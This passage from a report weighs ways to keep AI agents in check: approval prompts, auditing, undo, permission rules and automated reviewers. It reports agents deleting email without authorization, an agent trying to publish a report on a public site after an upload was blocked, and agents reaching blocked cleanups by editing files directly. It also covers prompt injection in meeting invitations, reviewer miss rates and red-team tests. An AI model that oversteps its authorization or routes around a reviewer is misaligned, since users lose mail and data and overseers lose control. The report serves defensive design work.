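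In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) concludes from the incident that an instruction in the prompt is not necessarily an enforced limit, and that a human may intervene too late once an agent is acting by itself.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. They told it to suggest deletions but not to act until the user said so. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, they sent a scripted message telling it to continue but not authorizing any deletion, and it deleted email in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had left out the instruction to wait.

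The researchers also tried repeating the instruction right after compaction, and unauthorized deletions fell to 13 sessions in 100. Better memory solves only part of the problem, because a model can still break a rule it has just read.

In wider tests, the summarizing systems kept on average only 17% of the inserted instructions. Storing the instructions separately from the summary raised this to more than 90%. These rates depend heavily on the model and the length of the session, and may not hold for the strongest current agents.

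Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 19% of the users' constraints. They dropped 36% of the instructions about how the agent should work, such as an order to ask first, but a much smaller share of the requirements for the finished product. A summary can therefore leave an agent with the task of cleaning the inbox but without the instruction to wait.

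Yue's case also shows that a stop control must work from wherever the user is. OpenClaw (2026) added phrases to its list of stop commands, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", two of the messages she had sent. The additions came in a test release dated February 24 in its version number, the day after her post. The release notes don't mention her, but they suggest that the software had passed such messages to the model as ordinary conversation.

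The current stop control still has gaps. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases that abort a task when the user sends one as a separate message. By default, other messages only steer the task in progress. "Stop deleting my mail" isn't on the list, so a frightened user could type it without stopping the task. Stopping a background process takes a separate command, which, according to the instructions, the user should ask the agent to run.

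A cancel button on the phone alert would be safer than a list of stop phrases, because the user wouldn't have to guess the right words. When the user presses it, the software should block all further tool calls, clear queued messages and end background processes, without relying on the model to carry out the stop. The software should then report what it stopped and what had already happened. If the agent's computer doesn't respond, the user needs another way to cut off access, such as withdrawing the agent's permission on the email provider's website.

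### When the consultant is asleep

Suppose the consultant assigns the four errands at 11 p.m. and goes to bed. With ten-minute notices, the agent could finish them all by midnight. When the consultant reads the notices at 7 a.m., every deadline for stopping an errand has passed, so the notices are only a record of what the agent did.

Prompt injection makes this worse, because an attacker can choose when to send a meeting invitation. If one arrives at 2 a.m. with planted instructions to forward the client's contract, the agent might announce the email at 2:01 and send it at 2:11, whereas per-action approval would have held it until the user responded in the morning.

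One remedy is to start the countdown only when the user opens the notice. This protects a user who is asleep, but the agent must then wait overnight, as it would with an approval prompt. A more selective remedy is to treat silence as either consent or refusal, depending on the action and whether the user is reachable.

| Action | Consultant awake and reachable | Consultant asleep or offline |
|---|---|---|
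| Delete 200 old emails | Announce the batch, then move it to the trash | Move it to the trash, but leave permanent deletion for the morning |
| Accept a meeting | Announce, then accept after an hour | Wait, unless the organizer needs an answer overnight |
| Reply to the client | Show the full text and file, with a long delay | Hold the reply |
| Buy an $80 ticket | Announce the seat and total, then buy | Buy within a preset limit if tickets may sell out; otherwise wait |

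In the table, the client reply gets the most cautious treatment, which fits one practitioner's view of overnight work. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, thought an agent could reasonably scan LinkedIn messages or track news while he slept, but wasn't sure he would let it answer customer feedback.

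Even during the day, notice can demand more of the consultant than approval does. The consultant can answer four approval requests together after a meeting, but four notices with ten-minute deadlines mean checking the phone during the meeting or accepting whatever the agent does.

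## The case for acting first and auditing afterwards

With after-the-fact auditing, the agent acts without waiting for approval, and the review comes later. If a consultant is on a six-hour flight, the agent can still answer a client or buy a concert ticket before the show sells out.

Suppose the consultant reviews the day's work at 6 p.m. The review screen groups the 200 deleted emails but lists three of them separately because they contain the word "warranty" or "invoice". It also shows the meeting in the calendar, the reply as the client received it, and the receipt for the ticket. The consultant restores one warranty email and finishes in two minutes. Answering four approval prompts might have taken no longer, but each would have interrupted the consultant during the day.

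### Why results can be easier to judge

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, argue that people can check an agent's work more easily by looking at the result than at the proposed action. They mainly mean code, since even experts struggle to tell what a program will do by reading it. They compare this to baking, where you learn more by tasting the cake than by checking the recipe. They concede that for some work, such as an audit report, checking the process may be better.

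For the consultant, the advantage of checking afterwards depends on the task. A rearranged calendar is easier to check than a list of eleven proposed changes, because any clashes are visible. The client reply is the same text before and after the agent acts, so checking it after it is sent is no easier. Deletions can be harder to judge afterwards, since a tidy inbox doesn't show what is missing. Most of the people Zhou and colleagues watched disliked checking only at the end, and others may too.

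Reviewing many actions together also lets the software direct the user's attention to the few that look wrong. The best evidence that software can do this comes from hospitals, which log every time an employee opens a patient's record. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes software that searches elsewhere in the hospital's database for a reason for each access, such as an appointment. At the University of Michigan Health System, it could explain over 94% of accesses, which would leave fewer than 6% for a person to examine.

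The same method could work for email. If the agent forwards a contract to an address that appears in no earlier thread, the software will find no explanation and can put that message at the top of the list. But an explained action can still be wrong. "The user asked to clear out old email" explains all 200 deletions, including the mistaken deletion of the warranty.

Supporters of auditing also doubt that strict controls work well in practice. Microsoft's *Retroactive security (slides)* claims that 40 years of experience show access control doesn't work, and proposes focusing on what actually happened rather than on everything that might. This is more an assertion than evidence, but Schneier's *Laissez-Faire Access Control* quotes a paper that argues more specifically that when a company's file system stops people from sharing files, they find other ways to share, which are rarely as secure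 or as easy to audit. Similarly, a consultant who is tired of prompts might click "always allow" or give the agent a password.

### Optimistic access control

The computer scientist Dean Povey developed this idea in a 1999 paper, "Optimistic Security". Most security systems are pessimistic, meaning they block everything an administrator hasn't explicitly allowed. An optimistic system allows everything except actions known to be dangerous, records what people do, and relies on an administrator to repair any damage.

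In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, Povey (1999) describes an employee who comes in early to print a project proposal before a deadline. Someone has changed the printer's settings, the employee isn't allowed to change them back, and the administrator can't be found. Ordinary security design accounts only for the risk of letting the employee change the settings, but Povey also considers the risk of refusing, which here is a missed deadline.

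He divides actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow; dangerous ones, which they forbid; and questionable ones, which may be reasonable but need privileges the person doesn't normally have. Optimistic access control is for questionable actions. It requires every permitted action to have a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state. The system must also identify each user and keep a log that nobody can alter, with enough information to reverse each action.

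Povey built a prototype called tudo for Unix computers. When a user changed a file, tudo first saved a copy in a protected area, then recorded the differences so that an administrator could undo the change. It could also save deleted files, but Povey advised against this for bulk deletions because the copies took up so much disk space. Storage is much cheaper now, and 200 emails take up very little space.

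Another limitation is that reversing an action may not undo its effects. If a user loosens the permissions on the password file for an hour, the administrator can restore them but can't be sure what the user did in the meantime. Similarly, if an agent shares a client folder through a public link, removing the link doesn't retrieve any copies that strangers have made.

Povey's argument assumes that people generally behave well, that questionable actions are rare, and that an administrator can repair the damage. The first two assumptions are weaker for an AI agent, because planted text can make it act against its user and it may take hundreds of actions a day. Povey thought the approach suited collaborative, urgent work such as health care but not financial systems, where the risk of fraud was too high. By that standard, the agent could rearrange the consultant's calendar without asking first,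 but it would need approval to spend the consultant's money.

### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals had a strong reason to let staff act first, since a doctor who can't open an unconscious patient's record may give the wrong treatment. Many record systems therefore have an emergency override, often called "break-the-glass", that lets staff open a record without the usual authorization. In the United States, health-privacy rules require a procedure for emergency access, according to the University at Buffalo's *Emergency Access Procedure Policy (UBIT HIPAA)*. Wales went further and gave clinicians unrestricted access to shared records, with all use subject to audit, according to *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*.

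Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle argue in *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems* that no set of rules can anticipate every circumstance, so medical staff should be able to authorize their own exceptions and justify them later. In their design, the computer checks little more than the user's identity before granting access. If an auditor later questions the access, the doctor must use logged evidence, such as a record of the patient's consent, to prove that a policy allowed it, and software checks the proof.

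An AI agent could keep similar evidence by linking each action to the request that justified it. The log would link the client reply to the consultant's instruction and the client's original question. If the agent forwarded a contract because of an instruction planted in a stranger's meeting invitation, the log would link that action only to the invitation.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital where staff used the override so often that it was no longer an exception. The logs were so large, and the reasons staff gave so uninformative, that checking them for misuse was impractical. An agent that acts all day could leave one person with the same kind of log.

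The hospital precedent is weaker support for auditing agents than it first appears, because a late reply to a client is rarely as serious as a delay in patient care. Hospitals accept later review because delay can kill and because employees who know about the log may behave better. Review can't undo the harm once an employee has read a diagnosis out of curiosity.

### An email store that could rewind

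Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, tried to let the people who run an email server reverse their mistakes. If an operator sets up a spam filter incorrectly, for example, it may discard legitimate mail for days. Restoring a backup would bring back the old settings but lose all the mail that had arrived since it was made.

Their solution had three steps, called rewind, repair and replay. The operator returns the whole server to a point before the mistake and fixes the filter. The software then repeats everything that users and outside senders did in the meantime, so the lost mail arrives again and passes through the corrected filter. This works because the software records each request, such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one", before the mail server processes it, so the server's errors don't affect the log.

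Replay can change things that people have already seen. If a message the user has read disappears, the software leaves a note in the mailbox with an apology and an explanation. If replay changes a message that the user had read and deleted, the software can restore it and let the user decide again. Similar conflicts would arise if the consultant reversed a week of an agent's filing after making other changes by hand.

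The tool needed only modest resources even then. A 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of history for 10,000 users. Rewinding the server for that many users took almost ten minutes. The storage system's built-in restore took only eight seconds, but the operator could not reverse it. In a follow-up study with human participants, Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) found that the tool made the service more dependable but also identified weaknesses in its behavior.

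The design does little for mail that has already left the server, and Brown and Patterson explicitly chose not to tackle unsending it. They did handle bounce messages, which tell senders that delivery has failed. The server sent a provisional notice immediately but held the final bounce for about four hours, so that the operator could fix a mistake and deliver the mail after all. Like a delayed send, this delayed an outside effect rather than reversing it.

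### GoEx: undo and damage confinement

Patil and colleagues applied these ideas to language models and coined the term "post-facto LLM validation" for letting a model act and then having a person judge the result. They added two safeguards, undo and damage confinement, and built both into GoEx, software that carries out a model's actions.

Undo is easiest when the software controls the system it changes. GoEx can use version control to return files to an earlier state. It can also hold a set of database changes open, so the user sees the real results before committing the changes or rolling them back.

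Deleting email from a service such as Gmail is harder to undo because GoEx can't return Google's servers to an earlier state. Patil and colleagues suggest that the software save a local copy of each message before deleting it, so that it can restore the message if the user objects. They call this "one potential solution" and don't report how often it works.

The software should confirm that it has saved the whole message, including attachments, before it sends the delete command. It also needs permission to put messages back, and a restored message may lose its labels or its place in a thread. The saved copies are a second store of private mail, which needs protection and an expiration date later than the next review. Moving the consultant's 200 emails to the trash would give much the same protection with less work.

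For other online services, GoEx looks up a reversing call in a table. If the table has none, GoEx asks the model to write one and later records whether it worked. The paper describes this approach as letting the model be "wrong at most once". Even one failure can do lasting harm, such as the loss of the only copy of a warranty. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know are reversible.

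Even a successful reversal may leave the harm in place. One of the paper's examples of undo is deleting a message sent in Slack, a workplace chat service, which doesn't help if a colleague has already read it.

When an action can't be undone, GoEx relies on damage confinement, limiting in advance how much harm the agent can do. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it. GoEx also checks which service the user's request names and uses only the credentials for that service, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give the agent access to the user's bank account. The right limit depends on how much risk the user will accept. Someone might tolerate an occasional pizza delivered to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account.

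In the paper's opening example, an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. The user can't unsend the email after it has been read, but an agent without permission to send mail can't do the errand. Finer limits would be more useful. For example, the software could let the agent send only to existing contacts, attach files only from one folder, and send no more than ten messages between reviews.

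Later work uses the saga, an older database technique that pairs each step of a long task with a compensating step. If an agent sends a mistaken notice, the compensating step might be to send a cancellation. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system in which a model plans the compensating steps in advance and software runs them in reverse order after a failure. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM also relies on the model for the details of the compensating calls, which the model may get wrong.

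Several designs now treat irreversible actions separately. *Cordon* (2026) distinguishes local changes, which software can roll back, from messages and other outside effects, which it must delay, audit or compensate for. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorization under a policy for actions that nothing can compensate for, such as sending email. *Task-State Governance* (2026) marks irreversible steps in its undo screen so that users don't expect the button to reverse them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

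### When auditing beats asking

A simple calculation can compare approval with auditing for a given kind of action. As before, *p* is the chance that an action is bad and *c* is the user's catch rate. *h* is the harm a bad action does if nobody stops or repairs it. The burden per action is *a* for approval, including the interruption and delay, and *b* for auditing. The audit finds a share *d* of the bad actions in time for repair, which undoes a share *u* of their harm.

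Approval lets through a share 1 − *c* of the bad actions, so its average cost per action is *a* + *p* × *h* × (1 − *c*). Auditing removes a share *d* × *u* of the harm, so its average cost is *b* + *p* × *h* × (1 − *d* × *u*). Approval is therefore better when

*p* × *h* × (*c* − *d* × *u*) > *a* − *b*.

Suppose that 1% of the agent's actions are bad, and that each action costs the user five cents of time to approve or one cent to audit. At $60 an hour, that is three seconds per prompt and 0.6 seconds per line of a list. Suppose also that the user catches 14% of bad actions when asked for approval. That figure comes from the evidence on human approvals discussed later in the report, and the other numbers are invented.

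If a bad deletion costs $10, the review finds half of bad deletions in time, and restoring the message undoes 95% of the harm, auditing removes 47.5% of the harm, compared with only 14% for approval. Auditing costs about 6 cents per deletion on average, and approval about 14 cents. Approval would be the better choice only if the user caught more than 87.5% of bad deletions.

Suppose a client email sent to the wrong person does $200 of harm, none of which can be undone. The left side of the inequality is now 28 cents, well above the four-cent difference in cost. Approval is the better design here even though the user misses 86% of the bad emails. But missed errors still cause an average loss of $1.72 per email, so the low catch rate remains a serious problem.

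This result also depends on the user answering the prompt quickly. Reading the whole email carefully would take half a minute of the user's time, worth 50 cents, and the user would have to catch about 25% of bad emails to justify it.

The comparison so far treats the two designs as alternatives, but a company can ask first and also audit later. Adding a prompt to an action that someone will audit anyway is worthwhile when

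*p* × *h* × *c* × (1 − *d* × *u*) > *a*.

This is the earlier rule for when a pause is worthwhile, with the loss that remains after repair written out in full. The table shows the average cost per action under each arrangement, including the remaining harm.

| Action | Assumptions | Approval only | Audit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an old email | $10 harm; half found in time; 95% undone | $0.14 | $0.06 | $0.11 |
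| Email a client | $200 harm; none undone | $1.77 | $2.01 | $1.78 |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | $80 harm; none undone | $0.74 | $0.81 | $0.75 |
| Buy a refundable ticket | $80 harm; half found in time; 90% undone | $0.74 | $0.45 | $0.44 |

Auditing alone is best for deletions, while using both approval prompts and auditing is slightly better for the refundable ticket. The choice of design therefore depends more on the seller's refund policy than on the ticket's price.

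People pay less attention as prompts multiply, so the catch rate falls. If prompts for deletions cut the consultant's catch rate on client emails from 14% to 7%, each client email would cost another 14 cents on average. A needless prompt therefore takes three seconds to answer and also makes people more likely to miss errors elsewhere. If the catch rate fell below 2%, approval would no longer be worthwhile even for the $200 email. Auditing has a similar weakness, because reviewers may find a smaller share of the errors in a longer log.

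### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each action separately, but an agent often repeats the same mistake. If it has the wrong contract on file, it may send that contract to ten clients before the evening review. With approval prompts, the consultant has ten chances to notice. At a 14% catch rate, the chance of noticing at least once is about 78% if each look is independent. The real figure is probably lower, because someone who overlooks the date on the first attachment is likely to overlook it again.

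Auditing also has benefits that the formula omits, such as learning from errors. A review shows what went wrong, so the user or developer can change the agent's instructions or permissions. At $200 per error, if those changes halved the error rate for client emails from 1% to 0.5%, they would save $1,000 over the next 1,000 emails. Rostad and Edsberg found that even the hospital's overloaded log was useful in this way, because the informative reasons staff gave for using the override suggested how to meet their needs without it. Users and developers can also learn from rejected approval requests, but only about errors that the user noticed in advance.

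Another benefit is deterrence. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied 444 employees of a large medical center who had opened patients' records without permission. The center emailed a warning to 219 of them on the night of the violation and did not email the other 225. Over the seven-month study, 2% of the warned employees opened records without permission again, compared with 40% of the others. The center chose whom to warn at random, although the paper describes the trial as nonrandomized. One author worked for Protenus, which sells monitoring software to hospitals.

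The warning presumably worked because employees remembered it and had something to lose. An AI agent may not retain a warning between sessions unless its software stores it, and it does not face disciplinary action. Changing its permissions is more dependable than warning it. Audits can still put pressure on the company that built the agent if customers or regulators see the results and can act on them.

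The formula also leaves out harm to other people unless the designer includes it in *h*. If the consultant's agent sends one client's contract to another, the consultant might lose $200 in goodwill while the first client loses a $2,000 negotiating advantage. Counting only the consultant's loss would understate the value of a prompt by a factor of 11.

Those other people can't approve the action, and they usually can't see the audit log either. In Denmark, however, citizens can read the log of who has opened their health records, and they receive a letter if a doctor with no treatment relationship to them has done so, according to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*. An email agent's software could at least prompt the consultant to tell the first client about the leak, so that the client could change tactics before the next round of negotiations.

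## The case for deciding in advance with rules and automated reviewers

Approval prompts and audits both require the user to look at individual actions. Supporters of rules and automated reviewers think users shouldn't have to do that for most actions. The user or a company decides once which kinds of action are acceptable, software applies the decision every time, and a second model reviews any action the rules don't settle. For example, the consultant's agent can buy the concert ticket under a spending limit set weeks earlier, but it can't send a client's contract to a stranger.

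Teaching slides on coding agents from UT Austin recommend choosing two settings "on purpose, once, instead of clicking through prompts": what the agent can touch and when it must ask.

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) argues that limits set in ordinary software outside the model still hold when text planted by an attacker changes what the model decides. The forum, an industry body for AI developers, suggests that an email agent might read messages only from trusted senders or write only to approved recipients. It concedes that such limits can make an agent less useful.

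### The order of the rules

Software usually checks the deny-list first, then the allow-list, and asks the user about anything left over. Docker's *Permissions* gives this order for the company's agent software. This order prevents a broad permission from overriding a specific ban. If the consultant lets the agent send email but forbids messages to a former business partner, the software still blocks those messages.

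According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Codex gets the same result by applying the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*.

The order matters when two rules cover the same action. Suppose the consultant allows all email to colleagues but wants to be asked about attachments, and the agent tries to email a colleague a spreadsheet. Docker's order would let the message go because it applies the allow rule before the ask rule. The order in Claude Code and Codex would produce a prompt. A user who copied the same rules from one product to another could lose a safeguard without noticing.

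### What lists leave out

A deny-list blocks only the actions its author thought of. The consultant might forbid the mail tool's "delete permanently" command, but the agent could still move messages to the trash and then empty it. A ban on attaching contracts doesn't stop the agent from sharing a link to the folder. Codex handles one version of this problem, in which a programmer allows a harmless command and the agent chains a destructive one to it. Codex splits simple chains and checks each part, but it treats a more complicated script as a single command.

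An allow-list guards against harmful actions that nobody anticipated, but it also holds up every legitimate action that nobody listed, such as replying to a new client or buying a ticket from an unfamiliar theater.

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in areas including banking, travel, email and calendars. For each task, they built tool calls that the task needed and calls that it didn't, then recorded which ones each control would allow. They weighted the unneeded calls by harm, counting an irreversible payment 27 times as much as a read.

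In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires changing one scheduled payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to use the same tool to redirect a different payment to the attacker's account. An allow-list that contains only tool names can only allow both calls or block both.

The researchers compared such a list with one that also fixed the exact details of each call. They also tested two research systems in which a model writes rules for each task. In AC4A, the model writes them once, from the user's request, while in Progent it revises them as the agent's tools return results.

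| Control | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Needed calls allowed | Planted attacks left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tool names | 36% | 100% | 99 of 609 |
| List of exact details | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 |
| AC4A | 11% | 72% | 46 of 609 |
| Progent | 10% | 90% | 34 of 609 |

The list of exact details did far better than the list of names, but the researchers wrote it from the benchmark's own solutions. A real user couldn't have written it in advance, because the new rent appears only in the notice. But the user could set a rule against changing the recipient of a scheduled payment or raising its amount by more than 10%, which would allow the new rent and block the redirected payment.

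Rules can also obstruct the work. With AC4A, the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 85.6% to 50.5%, partly because one wrongly refused step can make a whole task fail. Progent didn't reduce completion. When Progent couldn't revise its rules, the weighted share of unneeded calls it allowed rose from 10% to 16%. For the consultant, this favors rules that tighten during an errand. Once the agent has found the client's thread, for example, the software could let it reply only to the people in that thread.

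### Rules for the four errands

The consultant could start with a short set of rules, which the software checks from top to bottom.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Never | Delete email permanently or empty the trash |
| Never | Spend more than $100 in a day, including fees |
| Never | Send or share a client's contract with anyone but that client |
| Always | Move newsletters older than two years to the trash |
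| Always | Accept meetings with existing contacts when the calendar is free |
| Always | Buy event tickets from two named sellers |
| Ask | Everything else, including any email to a client |

If 170 of the 200 old emails are newsletters, the agent moves them to the trash and asks once about the other 30. It accepts the meeting if the organizer is a contact and the time is free. It buys the ticket and asks about the client reply. The consultant sees two prompts instead of four. If the meeting invitation contains a planted instruction to forward the contract to a stranger, the third rule blocks the message without a prompt, so the consultant can't approve it by mistake.

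The spending limit covers a whole day because a limit of $100 per purchase would allow any number of $80 tickets. The software also has to add up purchases made through different tools.

These rules can check addresses, amounts and folders, but not whether an action makes sense. An agent can send the right client last year's contract, or offer an unauthorized discount, without breaking any of them. The consultant has a chance to notice only because the agent must ask for approval before replying to the client.

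Even the price of a purchase can be a poor guide to whether the user wants it. Yan wrote a simulated day of 18 agent actions for a study of permissions. In it, the user asked for a $35 ride to the airport, and the agent also proposed $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass. A $30 limit per purchase would block the ride and allow the two purchases the user hadn't requested.

### How rules wear away

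Users often loosen their rules, and the best figures on this come from Claude Code. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of its active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. It says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which runs programs written in a particular language. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad as allowing any command, because the agent can write a Python program that does whatever a forbidden command would have done.

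Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules, so either about half or nearly all of the rule-writers had allowed almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

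Anthropic published these figures to support its automated reviewer, and they don't show how often a broad rule led to harm. Programmers also run far more commands than a consultant sends emails. But for consumer agents, permission to use a web browser freely is a close equivalent of the Python rule, because it lets them get around any rules for the mail tool.

Designers can slow this erosion. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer, suspends rules that it recognizes as too broad and restores them when the user leaves the mode, although Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. An email agent could go further by giving every permission an expiration date and showing the user what each one allowed in the past month.

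The software also needs to protect the rules from outsiders. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode's reviewer ignores custom settings stored in a project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise set its own permissions. Employees can add to their company's settings but can't remove any. An email agent should never take its rules from a shared document or an incoming message.

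### Sorting tools by consequence

Few people can write good rules about tools, since a tool's technical name may not reveal what it does. Yan built software that applies rules about consequences instead. A model reads each tool's name, description and the inputs it accepts, then labels what the tool can do, such as spending money or deleting something. The software stores these labels and, when the agent calls a tool, applies the user's rule for that consequence. If several rules apply, the software follows the strictest one.

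To test the labels, Yan had three people classify 120 tools and used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model's full set of labels matched the people's for 69% of tools, and its main label was right for 90%. Simple keyword matching did much worse.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This fallback helped only a little because the model was usually confident even when wrong, and only three of the 120 tools fell below its confidence threshold.

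These percentages count tools, not actions. If the model's label for a calendar tool omits that it also emails guests, the rule on sending won't apply to any invitation. But a person needs to correct the stored label only once, and a company whose email agent uses 30 tools could have someone check every label in an afternoon. The test set also contained many deliberately difficult tools and leaned toward software development, so the model might do better on an ordinary mail and calendar service.

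A correct label can still be too coarse, because Yan's software doesn't look at the details of each call. Yan concludes that the labels are not reliable enough to be a security boundary on their own. The rules also save users effort only when they choose "always" or "never", and most participants in Yan's study chose "ask" for most categories, as the next section describes.

### Predicting the user's answer

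Software can also infer a user's rules from past choices. The predictor with the 85.1% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues. They asked 205 people whether they would let an imaginary assistant share certain data with certain tools, such as a passport number with a travel-booking service. A model then predicted each person's other answers from their previous choices, the choices of similar people, and facts such as age and attitude to privacy.

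With no previous choices, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time. Choices from one to four earlier requests raised this to 77.7%, and a full history raised it to 85.1%. On the 26% of requests where its confidence was highest, accuracy reached 94.4%. A cautious product could therefore automate about a quarter of the decisions and leave the rest to the user.

The full predictor still approved 15.2% of the requests that users had refused, which is a serious error rate for private data. The test was also easier than real use, because Wu and colleagues included only cases where people had answered "always" or "never" and left out those where people wanted to be asked again.

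Even a predictor that perfectly matched a user's decisions would repeat the user's mistakes. None of the participants gave the right permission every time, and they shared data that a task didn't need much more often than they withheld data that it did. A predictor trained on a hurried consultant's approvals would learn to repeat the careless ones.

The study covered only data sharing, but Sharma and colleagues also tried the predictor on AgentDojo's payments, messages and bookings. Without any user history, it allowed 96% of the needed calls and 8% of the unneeded ones by weight, which was better than either set of model-written rules. But the agent completed 74.2% of its tasks with the predictor, compared with 85.6% without it.

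### What auto mode's reviewer sees

An automated reviewer judges each action as it arises, so nobody has to foresee it. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, Claude's auto mode uses such a reviewer but applies fixed rules first, so an action that matches a deny or ask rule never reaches the reviewer.

The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the contents of files, web pages and other tool results, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate check scans those contents before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

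For the client reply, such a reviewer would see the consultant's request and the outgoing message, but not the client's email. It could notice that the message offers a discount that wasn't in the request. But it might not be able to tell whether the agent took an unfamiliar address from the client's email or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback in return for better protection against planted text.

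The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons at length before deciding. It compares the action with more than 20 kinds of forbidden behavior, such as mass deletion and sending internal data outside the company, then considers exceptions and what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clear out old email" might not authorize deleting 200 messages.

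When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. After repeated refusals, the software returns decisions to the user, or ends the session if it has no way to ask. A user who was asleep would wake up to find the task unfinished.

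Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add other actions that the reviewer must always refuse. A consultant, for example, might block sending one client's files to another.

### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic tested an early version of its reviewer for false alarms, meaning harmless actions it blocked, on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It tested for misses, meaning actions the reviewer should have blocked but allowed, on 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

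The quick first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions. Adding the slower second stage cut the share of ordinary calls blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%. That 17% is about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The full system also missed 5.7% of the artificial leaks.

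In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, the reviewer treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. The same error could occur with email, where a reviewer might read "Sort out the contract question with her" as permission to concede the point.

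An email product could also adapt this two-stage design. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, which is reasonable when a programmer can restore most files. For messages that nobody can unsend, the product could stop after the first stage and show the user every flagged message. At the rates measured for code, the user would see about one in 12 harmless emails.

A reviewer with a 17% miss rate could greatly reduce the cost of missed errors. Using the earlier figures for client emails, including $200 of harm per error, misses would cost an average of 34 cents per email, compared with $1.72 if a user caught only 14% of errors. This assumes that the reviewer performs as well on email as on code, which the published tests don't establish.

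### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic also hired two companies to test auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and Apollo then retested it with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

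Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without a reviewer, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so it's hard to tell from this result how much the reviewer contributed.

The same test is more informative about Codex. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, having an automated reviewer check the agent's actions reduced the attack success rate by about 69%, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI updated that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current version may perform differently.

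Auto mode has since become the built-in default for terminal sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The change brings automated review to people who don't write software, but the error rates Anthropic published with the announcement come only from Claude Code.

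### When the request is vague

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favorable result for deliberately ambiguous requests. The researchers wrote 128 prompts for AmPermBench, a benchmark based on maintaining software systems. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left the exact target, the acceptable risk or the number of things affected unclear. The researchers then judged 253 actions that the agent took in response.

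Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. One reason was that the reviewer never checked edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all actions. When the usual command for a cleanup task was missing, agents often got the same result by editing a file directly. Among the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

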